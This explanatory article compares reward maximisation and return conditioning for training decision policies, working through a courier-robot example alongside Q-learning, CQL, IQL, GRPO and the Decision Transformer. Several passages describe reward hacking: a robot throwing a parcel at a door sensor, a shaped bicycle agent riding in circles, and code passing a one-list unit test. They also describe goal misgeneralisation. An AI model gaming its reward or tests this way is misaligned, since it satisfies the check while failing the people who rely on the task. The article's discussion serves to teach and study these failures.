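# Giving goals to sequential decision policies: reward maximisation and return conditioning

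## Goals, rewards and returns

Sequential decision making means choosing a series of actions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is chosen. Steering a car and adjusting a drug dose over a course of treatment are both examples. A program chooses its actions by following a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Nobody can write this rule by hand for complicated problems, so designers train it, which requires them to express in numbers what they want it to achieve.

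There are two established ways to use those numbers. In reward maximisation, the designer writes a function that scores what happens, and training adjusts the policy to maximise its expected total score. In return conditioning, the designer labels records of past behaviour with the total score that followed, and trains a network to predict the recorded actions from the situation and the label. A user then supplies a high score as the label to get the behaviour that goes with it. Both approaches belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with acting for reward, but return conditioning trains its network by supervised learning, which means learning to predict answers from examples that include the correct ones.

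### The courier robot

For example, a robot might carry parcels from a depot to a customer's door. The door is three moves away through a courtyard or five by road. The robot loses 1 point for every move and gains 10 for handing over the parcel, which ends the trip.

The state is whatever about the present situation affects what happens next; here the robot's position is enough. The actions are the moves the robot can make, plus handing over the parcel. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such problems, consists of the states, the actions, a rule for how likely each next state is given the present state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), one of the papers that brought return conditioning to wide attention, uses the same description, so reward maximisation and return conditioning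 address the same formal problem.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. This is less restrictive than it seems, because the designer can add other relevant variables to the state, such as the battery level if the battery runs down over the day. A harder problem is that the robot may not observe the full state, because its camera shows only what lies ahead and two corridors can look alike. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to give the policy a sequence of past observations as well as the latest one.

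A trajectory is the record of one episode: the states met, the actions taken and the rewards received. The return is the sum of its rewards, and the return-to-go is the sum from the present step to the end. A trip through the courtyard looks like this:

| Step | Position | Action | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot | Enter the courtyard | −1 | 7 |
| 2 | Courtyard, near side | Move on | −1 | 8 |
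| 3 | Courtyard, far side | Move on | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | Customer's door | Hand over the parcel | +10 | 10 |

The return is 7. The return-to-go rises from 7 to 10 because it excludes penalties already received. A trip by the road has a return of 5.

Many textbooks use a discount factor to shrink later rewards. This is a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Returns here are plain sums of rewards, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1.

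Without the courier's charge of 1 per move, the courtyard and road routes both return 10, and so does a trip that circles the building all afternoon before delivering. Murphy shows the same thing in a grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, stepping towards the goal and stepping away from it can have equal value, since the agent can still get there later. The designer can make the agent prefer the shorter path by setting a discount of 0.9, or by charging for each step as in the courier example.

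### Value, Q-value and advantage

A return describes one trip. To compare choices, a designer needs averages over the trips that could have followed, and these depend on the policy. Suppose the robot's policy picks the courtyard half the time and the road half the time, and then carries straight on. The value of the depot under this policy is the expected return from there, (7 + 5) / 2 = 6. The Q-value of an action is the expected return if the robot takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards: 7 for the courtyard, 5 for the road. The advantage is the difference between them,

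A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which gives +1 for the courtyard and −1 for the road. Weighted by how often the policy takes each action, advantages always average to zero, so a positive advantage marks an action as better than the policy's present habit in that state. It need not be a good action in any wider sense.

In this building, the Q-value equals the return of a single trip because nothing happens by chance. If the courtyard gate stuck on half of all days and added four steps to the robot's trip, a trip through the courtyard would return either 7 or 3, and its Q-value would be 5, no better than the road. Trips on days when the gate didn't stick would still be recorded with a return of 7.

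Murphy writes the probability of a whole trajectory as a product, which shows where the chance comes in. Leaving out any randomness in the rewards themselves, it is

p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where τ is the trajectory, π the policy and P the environment's rule for the next state. Training can change only the π terms. The return depends on all of them.

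### Where the experience comes from

Suppose an older controller has run the robot for a hundred trips, ninety by the road and ten through the courtyard. This controller is the behaviour policy, meaning the policy that produced the data. It need not be skilled, and Chen and colleagues allow the data to come from any mixture of policies.

Learning from such a fixed set of trajectories is called offline learning, and learning while collecting new ones is called online learning. Murphy explains that offline learning is harder because the data do not show what would have followed from actions that nobody took, and the learner cannot try them. If the building has a goods lift that none of the hundred trips used, an offline learner has no evidence about whether taking it would be better or worse. An online learner can send the robot into the lift to find out, but something may go wrong when it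 does.

Whether a method maximises reward or conditions on return is a separate question from whether it learns online or offline. A large family of methods maximises reward from fixed data. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) points out that return conditioning was first proposed for online learning. The offline version came later.

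### A quantity to maximise, or a label to request

Reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

π* = the policy π that maximises E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where the actions come from π.

For the courier, with the gate working, that policy always takes the courtyard. The training process uses the goal to judge which policies are better, but in the basic setup the finished policy has no input for the goal. A user who later wants the robot to save battery instead of time has to change the reward function and train again. Designers can add an input, such as a destination, and train one policy to serve many destinations, but training still aims to increase a score for each one.

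Return conditioning instead gives the goal to the network as an input. Each action in the hundred recorded trips is labelled with the return-to-go that followed it. At the depot, this gives ninety examples with the label 5 and the action "take the road", and ten with the label 7 and the action "enter the courtyard". A network trained to predict actions from positions alone would copy the old controller and take the road nine times in ten, for an average return of 5.2. If the network also receives the label as an input, a user can enter 7 to get the courtyard or 5 to get the road.

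Brandfonbrener and colleagues give the general form of return conditioning. Training chooses the policy π(a | s, g) that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, given the state s and the return g of the trajectory in which they occurred. To use the policy, the user replaces this recorded return with a target return of their choice.

The target return has to change as the robot acts, so Chen and colleagues subtract each reward from the target. A courier with a target of 7 receives a reward of −1 for its first move, so the remaining target is 7 − (−1) = 8. It then rises to 9, and to 10 at the door. These are the returns-to-go in the table above, so on an uneventful trip the network receives the same labels as in training.

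Standard methods learn to predict rewards, but *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes a method that takes them as inputs, treating them as commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". The training commands come from hindsight. Whatever the agent did between two moments, it collected some amount of reward, so the record is a correct example of obeying the command to collect that amount in that time. By Schmidhuber's count, one trial of 1,000 steps provides roughly half a million such examples. None of them needs to come from a good performance, since a poor one is still an accurate example of how to get a low return.

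### Intention, written reward and learned behaviour

So far the courier's reward has represented what its owner wants. In practice the two can differ, and the trained policy's behaviour can differ from both. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies so that the system can learn, and what the system actually does.

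The courier's designer wants, roughly, for the parcel to reach the right person promptly and undamaged, without anyone tripping over the robot on the way. The written reward is −1 per move and +10 when a sensor at the door registers the parcel, which leaves out damage and bystanders. Few designers could list everything they left out, because they think of much of what they want only when something violates it. The reward used in training is therefore a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designer wants. A proxy can still work well. CSET gives the example of language models, where predicting the next word has turned out to be a powerful, though far from perfect, proxy for giving a sensible response.

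Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the written objective but misses the intended outcome. When the objective is a reward, this is commonly called reward hacking. For example, a courier that throws the parcel at the sensor from the courtyard wall would collect its 10 points even though the vase inside breaks.

A policy can also go wrong under a reward with no such flaw. DeepMind (2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not carry over as intended, so it competently pursues the wrong goal. Suppose that in every training trip the customer's door was the one at the end of the corridor. "Go to the customer" and "go to the end of the corridor" then earn identical rewards, so the reward gives no basis for selecting one over the other. If the customer moves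 to another office, a policy that learned the corridor version will drive smoothly to the old door. A robot that spins in circles after the move has also failed, but this is not goal misgeneralisation, because the robot is not competently pursuing any goal.

These cases need different checks. A designer can look for omissions in the written reward by reading it or by asking what else would score well. To detect that the policy has learned the corridor as its goal instead of the customer, the designer has to observe its behaviour in a situation where the two goals require different actions.

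The reward hypothesis, which Murphy traces to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is the claim that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. Murphy says that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even if it is true, the reward may be hard to compute from one moment to the next. Murphy gives the example of the video game Minecraft, where a single frame may not show whether an agent has sheared a sheep to obtain wool. Researchers using the game trained a separate model to score the last several frames against a written description of the goal, but these scores are learned estimates and contain errors.

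### What return conditioning adds to the specification

Return conditioning has the same problems, because a return is a sum of rewards. Without a reward function, the training data cannot be labelled with returns. If the door sensor gives the reward even when the parcel arrives in pieces, such a trip through the courtyard is labelled 7 in the training data, the same as a careful one.

Return conditioning also requires two decisions that plain reward maximisation does not. The first is which data to train on. With the hundred trips above, the network can learn both the courtyard and the road. If the ten courtyard trips were deleted, no example would connect the depot with a return of 7, however well the reward function described what the owner wants.

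Someone also has to choose the target return. Murphy says a typical choice is the highest return seen in training, which is 7 for the courier. For an agent that keeps learning as it acts, one of Schmidhuber's suggestions is to ask for twice the highest return it has achieved. That would be 14 for the courier, and no route in the building has a return that high. The guarantees that Brandfonbrener and colleagues give require, among other conditions, that the user know the right value to ask for and that the data contain trajectories that achieved it. If the data contain no such trajectories, the network still outputs an action, but the data don't determine which one.

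A sensible target can become unsupported during a trip. Suppose the robot starts with a target of 7, reaches the near side of the courtyard with 8 still to collect, and loses a step to a slipping wheel. The update raises the target to 9, but every recorded trip from that position went on to collect 8. Setting the target too low causes a simpler problem. An operator who enters 5 gets the slow road, even though the reward is correct and the network could have taken the courtyard.

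## The case for maximising a specified reward

A designer who maximises reward doesn't have to choose a target return, so nobody needs to know beforehand that 7 is the highest return possible in the courier's building. Advocates add that maximising reward improves the average outcome rather than aiming for one lucky trip, and that the trained policy can do better than whoever supplied its data. The method also provably reaches the best possible policy under stated conditions, and all these claims derive from one equation.

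### Working backwards from the door

The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of acting now to the value one step later:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ × max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Q* is the Q-value under the best possible policy, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action, averaged over the states the robot might reach.

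For the courier, with γ set to 1, we calculate backwards from the door, where handing over the parcel is worth 10. The last move through the courtyard is worth −1 + 10 = 9, the move before it is worth 8, and entering the courtyard is worth 7. The same calculation along the road gives 5 at the depot, so the best policy enters the courtyard.

The equation is more useful when outcomes depend on chance. At every step it averages over the outcomes the robot can't control and maximises over the actions it can choose. The gate that sticks on half of all days made the courtyard no better than the road. Suppose there is also a side passage that leads from the near side of the courtyard to the door in three moves, and the robot can see from the near side whether the gate is stuck. On a good day it can still collect 8, and on a bad day it can take the passage and collect 7. Entering is then worth −1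 + (8 + 7)/2 = 6.5, which makes the courtyard the better route again.

Anyone who knows all the probabilities can solve the equation directly, a method known as dynamic programming. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, finds that dynamic programming generally matches or beats learning from samples wherever a computer can carry it out. Reinforcement learning is for cases where there are too many states to sweep through or where building a simulator is easier than writing down the probabilities.

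### Q-learning

Q-learning replaces the averages with experience. The learner keeps a table of estimated Q-values, and after each step it moves one entry part of the way towards what the Bellman equation says that entry should be:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate η sets how far the entry moves. If every entry starts at 0, η is 1, and somebody drives the robot through the courtyard four times, the table develops like this:

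| After trip | Enter courtyard | Move on (near side) | Move on (far side) | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | −3 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The delivery's effect on the estimates moves back one step per trip, and the estimate for the courtyard falls until that effect reaches it. A robot that always took the action with the highest current estimate would abandon the courtyard after one trip, because the estimate for the untried road would still be 0. Learners therefore have to explore, for instance by sometimes choosing a random action.

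Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if the table has an entry for each state and action, the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The data can come from an unskilled driver, because the update uses the maximum Q-value over the possible next actions rather than the value of the action the driver took.

Most practical problems are too large for a table of Q-values. A neural network can estimate Q-values for states it was not trained on, but the convergence proof no longer applies. Rawat notes that no global convergence guarantee exists outside the tabular setting, and that these algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it.

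### The policy gradient

Q-learning has to find the best next action at each update, which is awkward when the action is a steering angle. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Write θ for the policy's parameters and J for its expected return, which is the return of each trajectory weighted by its probability. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the long product for a trajectory into a sum. The terms for the environment do not depend on θ, so they drop out:

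∇J = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The learner can estimate the gradient of expected return from sampled trajectories alone, without knowing how the environment works. It runs the policy, records each trajectory's return, and makes the actions on high-return trajectories more probable. Since an action cannot change earlier rewards, the return-to-go (the sum of rewards from that action onward) can replace the full return. Subtracting the state's value from the return-to-go gives an estimate of the advantage.

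The courier example shows why that subtraction helps. Let the policy choose the courtyard with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), starting at θ = 0, so that both routes are equally likely. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is +0.5 for the courtyard and −0.5 for the road. Multiplying by the raw returns gives 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 after a courtyard trip and 5 × (−0.5) = −2.5 after a road trip. These estimates average to the correct slope of 0.5, but each is far from it. With the advantages of +1 and −1, either trip gives exactly 0.5. Increasing θ by 0.5 raises the probability of choosing the courtyard from 50% to about 62%.

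### Pessimism about untried actions

Both methods can be used offline, where the claim about beating the demonstrators is hardest to defend. A network that copies the hundred recorded courier trips earns 5.2 on average, while Q-learning on the same trips can work out that the courtyard is worth 7 and take it every time. But Q-learning also has to estimate the value of the goods lift, which nobody has used. If its network happens to output 12 for the lift, the maximum in the update selects that value, and offline training has no trial runs to correct the error.

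Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, guard against this with a method called CQL, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

α × ( average Q of the actions the learned policy would take − average Q of the recorded actions )

Minimising it lowers the estimates for actions that the policy favours but that do not appear in the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the policy does not exceed its true value if α is large enough, and that the α required shrinks as the amount of data grows.

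Ignoring sampling error, their formula subtracts α × (1/0.9 − 1), or 0.11α, from the value of always taking the road, which 90% of the trips took, and α × (1/0.1 − 1), or 9α, from the value of always taking the courtyard. At α = 0.1 the estimates are 4.99 for the road and 6.1 for the courtyard, so the better route still ranks first. At α = 0.3 they are 4.97 and 4.3, so the designer would reject a route that worked all ten times. The penalty grows without limit as an action's share of the data approaches zero, which rules out the lift.

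Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the lift by never asking for its value. Their method, IQL, has three parts:

1. Fit a value V(s) to the Q-values of the recorded actions, giving weight τ to errors where the Q-value is above V and 1 − τ to errors where it is below.
2. Fit each Q-value to the reward plus V of the next state, with ordinary squared error.
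3. Train the policy to copy the recorded actions, weighting each by e^(β × advantage).

At the depot, the recorded Q-values are 5 for ninety trips and 7 for ten. The fitted value V is the plain average, 5.2, when τ = 0.5. It rises to 6 at τ = 0.9 and 6.83 at τ = 0.99, and it approaches 7, the value of the best recorded action, as τ approaches 1. If V is 6 and β is 3, the ten courtyard examples together outweigh the ninety road examples by about 45 to 1, so the copied policy takes the courtyard 98% of the time. The lopsided weighting applies only to the choice of action. The second part uses ordinary averaging, so a lucky outcome isn't mistaken for a good decision.

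Maximising reward from recorded data can beat the demonstrators by a wide margin, but on some data it adds little. Kostrikov and colleagues tested IQL on a small maze where one recorded trajectory was optimal and 99 were random, and it recovered values close to the true optimum. On six harder tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze, plain copying scored 100.2 in total, CQL 303.6 and IQL 378.0. The data for the larger mazes contain few or no near-optimal trips to copy, so a good score there depends on joining parts of different trips. Copying was far more competitive on tasks with robot arms and hands, scoring 259 against 238.2 for CQL and 277.9 for IQL.

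Reward maximisation can also keep improving a policy through online training after it has learned from recorded data. IQL's total score in the mazes rose from 370.1 to 473.7 after a million steps of online training.

### Four ways to write the reward

Every calculation so far took the rewards −1 and +10 as given. The simplest way to get such numbers is to write them by hand, but the designer must then decide how large each penalty should be relative to the others. If each move carries a penalty of 1 and scuffing a wall carries a penalty of 2, a robot that maximises reward will scuff the wall whenever that saves three moves. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes earlier researchers on how hard it is to assign a meaningful number to a scuffed wall or a dropped fork.

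A handwritten reward may also come too rarely to learn from. A robot that gets 10 points at the door and nothing elsewhere may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping, but these can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at a goal. If it also gains 3 points for each step in the right direction, it can earn more by riding in circles for ever than by reaching the goal. This happened in earlier research, when a learner that was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

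Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the change in potential for every move:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the potentials in the payments along a trip cancel except for the first and last, so a loop earns no net payment. Suppose the courier's potential is minus the number of moves left on the shortest route, so it is −3 at the depot and 0 both at the door and once the trip is over. The courtyard trip now returns 10 instead of 7, and the road trip returns 8 instead of 5. Both returns rise by 3, so the gap between them is unchanged.

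The general proof is to subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, which gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with solution Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state change by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also prove that with any other added reward, the best policy under the new reward may be suboptimal under the original one, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

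Potential-based shaping requires a potential, which is a rough estimate of how well things can go from each state. The ideal potential is the optimal value. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for Q-learning the shaping rewards have the same effect as initialising the Q-table with those estimates. A bad potential therefore does not change the goal, but it can make learning very slow. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning on robots relied on simpler bonuses that can change the best policy.

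Designers can also learn a reward from preferences, which spares them the pricing. People look at pairs of trips and say which they prefer, and a network learns a reward R that predicts their answers. The usual model is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

A trip that scores 2 points more than another should win 88% of comparisons. The designer has to collect comparisons that cover the kinds of behaviour training will produce, and the people making them have to be able to see what matters. A person who watches only the robot's route will not notice a broken vase in the parcel. The policy then maximises a network's estimate of these people's judgements.

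A checker is a program that computes the reward from the result. For a mathematics problem, it can compare the final answer with a known one. For software, it can run unit tests, short programs that call the code and check its output. Checkers are consistent, need little compute, and don't require examples of how to solve the problem. However, the designer must be able to define success as something a program can test, and must write tests that only a correct solution passes. If a sorting function is tested on only one list, code that always returns the sorted version of that list earns the full reward.

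### Reasoning models and agents

Checkers are behind the most prominent recent use of reward maximisation, the training of language models to reason. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of one), and the reward arrives when the answer is complete. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It is a policy gradient method that gets its advantages by comparing attempts at the same problem:

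1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem.
2. The checker scores each answer.
3. The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage, and lowers it for the others. A limit on how far each probability can move in one round keeps the updates stable.

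If two answers out of eight pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token in a passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each token in a failing one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained in this way from a base language model. The reward depended on the correctness of the final answer and the format of the response. During training, the model's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Because DeepSeek showed it no worked solutions at this stage, this is good evidence that reward maximisation can go beyond its demonstrators, although the base model had already been trained on a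 great deal of human mathematics.

Developers train agents in the same way, but over longer trajectories. A coding agent may read files, edit them and run commands dozens of times before the tests produce a single reward, so developers have to grade all of its steps with one number. By December 2025, Murphy's survey had a separate part on training over many turns, including how to handle invalid actions and assign credit to each turn. In March 2026, Rawat listed the post-training of language models among the field's real deployments, along with recommendation systems, marketplaces and physical control. He also warned that the methods remain brittle, need a great many samples and depend on accurate simulators. In software and mathematics, running the tests or checking the answer largely replaces a simulator, which helps explain why progress there has been so quick.

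### Goals that no reward expresses

The case would be stronger still if the reward hypothesis were true, meaning that any goal could be expressed as a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and gambles between them. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the goal if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms.

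Four of the five axioms come from the classical theory of expected utility. Given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them. The preferences contain no cycles. A designer who prefers A to B still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of C. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is as good as B. The fifth axiom concerns time. Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, the discount for that step.

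Abel and colleagues had already shown that Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, cannot express some reasonable-looking tasks. They found such cases whether the task is stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the position.

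For example, suppose the courier makes a morning and an afternoon round, each by the left or the right corridor, and the owner wants it to use a different corridor each time. The reward can depend only on the round and the corridor. The returns of left-then-right and right-then-left then add up to the same four rewards as those of left-left and right-right. If both varied schedules return 10, the two repetitive ones must also total 20. If one of these returns 9, the other returns 11, so they cannot both be worse than the varied schedules.

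The designer can easily fix this by also recording the morning's corridor in the state and rewarding a change directly. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or reports that none exists. In almost every setting they tried with small random environments, no reward could express some of the tasks. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so the designer needs to know where the policy will run.

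Other goals conflict with the axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints, such as "deliver as many parcels as possible, provided that the average number of breakages stays below a limit", can violate the rule that mixing two options with the same chance of a third should not change which one is preferred. Aversion to risk can make the right action depend on past luck. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 point by chance and may then choose 0 or 1 more. If it dislikes variance enough, it will choose whichever makes the total 1. Recording the first result in the state solves that case. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express goals that have several objectives, are sensitive to risk, or are "modal", meaning that they concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

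*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to a deeper restriction, which is that a single number cannot represent goals that a person considers incomparable. Bowling and colleagues suggest justice and mercy as an example. An advocate of reward maximisation can reply that a machine that must act will in effect rank the options anyway. That is true of its choices, but it does not help the designer decide what the ranking should be.

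### What the reward has to get right

The reward does not have to be exact. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping. Small errors also do limited harm. If, after any such adjustment, the expected return under the written reward is within ε of the true value for every policy, the policy that scores highest falls short of the truly best one by at most 2ε. This is because the written reward can overestimate the chosen policy's return by up to ε and underestimate the best policy's return by up to ε. If the courier's reward is off by no more than half a point per trip, the owner loses at most one point per trip by maximising it.

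The bound is demanding because it must hold for every policy that training could find, including ones that no demonstrator tried and the designer never imagined. A reward may be accurate to within half a point on all hundred recorded trips and still give 10 points for throwing a parcel at the sensor.

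## The case for conditioning on a desired return

Advocates of return conditioning say that training is as stable as other supervised learning and that the policy stays close to behaviour in the training data. The user also gets one network that can perform at many levels.

Suppose roadworks have lengthened the courier's road route to seven moves, so its return is now 3. Of 100 new recorded trips, 20 go through the courtyard, with a return of 7, and 80 take the road.

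### Turning the Q-value upside down

A reward measures how well an action turned out but doesn't identify the correct action. In 2004, Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich wrote that there was, in general, no way to turn reinforcement learning entirely into supervised learning. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) quote this claim in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* and get round the problem with Schmidhuber's idea that every sequence of actions is a correct example of how to get the return it produced.

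In upside-down reinforcement learning, a "behaviour function" takes a state and a desired return and gives a probability for each action. The name refers to the reversal of a Q-function, which predicts the return from a state and an action. The agent's command also includes the number of steps in which to collect the return, which can change the correct action. In one published example, the first action earns 2 but leads to a state whose only exit gives a reward of −1, while the second earns 1 and ends the episode. An agent told to collect 1 should take the second action if it has one step and the first if it has two.

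In a small problem, the behaviour function can be computed by finding all the recorded stretches that start in the given state, last the given number of steps and earn the given total, then calculating the share that begin with each action. Exact matches are rare in large problems, so a network has to generalise from similar cases. Other supervised learners can also do this. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) also allows a random forest, a collection of decision trees.

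Srivastava and colleagues had their agent gather its own data. It started with random episodes, kept the best ones and trained on them. It then acted on commands for slightly ambitious returns, chosen between the average return of its best episodes and one standard deviation above that average. It did about as well as one standard algorithm and worse than another at landing a simulated spacecraft. It beat both on a video game, but learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than the algorithms it was compared with. When the researchers held back all reward until the end of each episode, the standard algorithms became unstable, slowed down badly or failed, while the upside-down agent kept much of its performance.

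Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed a very similar method at the same time and derived it from reward maximisation. They look for the policy with the highest expected return, subject to a limit on how far its trajectories may stray from the recorded ones. The solution gives each trajectory a probability proportional to

p(τ) × e^(R(τ)/λ)

where p(τ) is the trajectory's share of the recorded data, R(τ) is its return, and λ is larger when the limit is stricter. Trajectories with the same return get the same factor, so their shares relative to one another stay as recorded. A learner can therefore imitate the recorded behaviour at each return, and get all of its improvement by asking for high returns more often. For the courier, λ = 2 means asking for 7 on 65% of trips, and λ = 1 means asking for it on 93%.

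Kumar, Peng and Levine reported that their methods still performed worse than the best reward maximisers. On fixed data, the version conditioned on returns did about as well as simply imitating the data. Conditioning on an estimated advantage worked better, but it requires a learned value function.

### The Decision Transformer, step by step

Two years later, Chen and colleagues got much better results from fixed data. They treated a trajectory as a sequence, like a sentence, and trained the type of network that generates text. This is a transformer, which takes in a series of tokens and computes each output from a weighted combination of the tokens so far. The method has four steps:

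1. **Label.** Attach the return-to-go to every step of every recorded trajectory.
2. **Arrange.** Write each step as three tokens: return-to-go, state, action. A courtyard trip becomes "7, depot, enter courtyard, 8, near side, move on, 9, far side, move on, 10, door, hand over". Learned layers convert each token into a vector of the same size and add a vector for the time step.
3. **Train.** Sample a stretch of K steps, which makes 3K tokens, and train the network to predict each action from the tokens before it. The loss is cross-entropy for discrete choices and squared error for continuous ones, such as how hard to drive a joint.
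4. **Run.** Enter a target return and the first state. Carry out the action that the network outputs, subtract the reward received from the target, append the new target and state, and repeat. Drop anything older than K steps.

The return and the state come before the action in the token sequence, so the network can use both to predict it. A mask hides the action being predicted and everything after it. Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go as labels instead of individual rewards because the user has to be able to state the request in advance. Before a trip starts, there are no rewards to enter, but the owner can already say what total they want.

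In the paper's experiments, training the network to predict states and returns as well as actions did not improve its performance. The standard version therefore predicts only actions, so nothing in its output would show the courier's owner that a target of 14 is impossible.

### What the network learns from unlimited data

Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Consider all the examples with the same state and the same return. If a fraction p of them enter the courtyard and the network gives that action probability q, the average log-probability is

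p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the policy therefore gives each action its share of the matching examples, P(a | s, g).

There are two ways to write the probability that action a and return g occur together in state s. One is P(a | s, g) × P(g | s). The other is β(a | s) × P(g | s, a), where β is the behaviour policy. Setting them equal and dividing gives the formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use to analyse return conditioning:

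π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The policy starts from the recorded behaviour and makes an action more probable if the requested return followed it more often than it followed the average action. For the courier at the depot, this gives:

| Target return | Courtyard | Road |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.2 × 1 / 0.2 = 1 | 0.8 × 0 / 0.2 = 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 × 0 / 0.8 = 0 | 0.8 × 1 / 0.8 = 1 |

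Asking for a return of 7 selects the courtyard every time, though only a fifth of the recorded trips used it. Copying the trips without return labels would give an average return of 3.8. If the owner asks for 5, which none of these trips returned, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

Under this formula, the policy repeats the operators' own mix of ways to earn the requested return, rather than choosing the best one. Suppose that on 5 of the 20 courtyard trips, the operator drove the robot round the fountain for four extra moves, so that those trips also returned 3. When asked for 3, the policy now enters the courtyard and circles the fountain with probability 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.85, or about 6%, and takes the road otherwise. P(g | s, a) depends on what the operators did later in the trip as well as on the action a.

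Squared error instead trains the network to output the average of the matching actions. If half the operators steered left round a pillar and half steered right, the average action steers straight into the pillar. In *RvS* (short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning), Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) tested one remedy. They divided continuous actions into discrete options and had the network give a probability for each. On five goal-reaching tasks, this worked at least as well as predicting a single bell curve.

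Return conditioning can find the best possible policy if nothing in the environment happens by chance. Suppose the user asks for the highest return that any policy could achieve from the starting state. Every recorded trip with that return was a best possible trip, so a policy that imitates only those trips is optimal. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove this for unlimited data in which that return has positive probability. The argument fails when outcomes depend partly on chance, because a bad decision can also earn the highest return through luck.

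### Staying close to the data

The formula also restricts the policy to actions that people have tried. An action that nobody took has β = 0, so its probability is zero for every return in the data. The courier therefore never takes the unused goods lift, and the designer doesn't need a penalty or an estimate of the lift's value to prevent this.

Conditioning on a return also limits how probable a rare action can become. P(g | s, a) cannot exceed 1, so an action's probability is at most its recorded share divided by the share of trips that earned the target. One trip in five earned a return of 7, so conditioning on that return can make an action at most five times as probable as in the data. If operators had taken the lift on one trip in a thousand, the policy would choose it at most 0.5% of the time. The limit is much looser for rare returns. A target earned on one trip in 10,000 could make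 an equally rare action certain.

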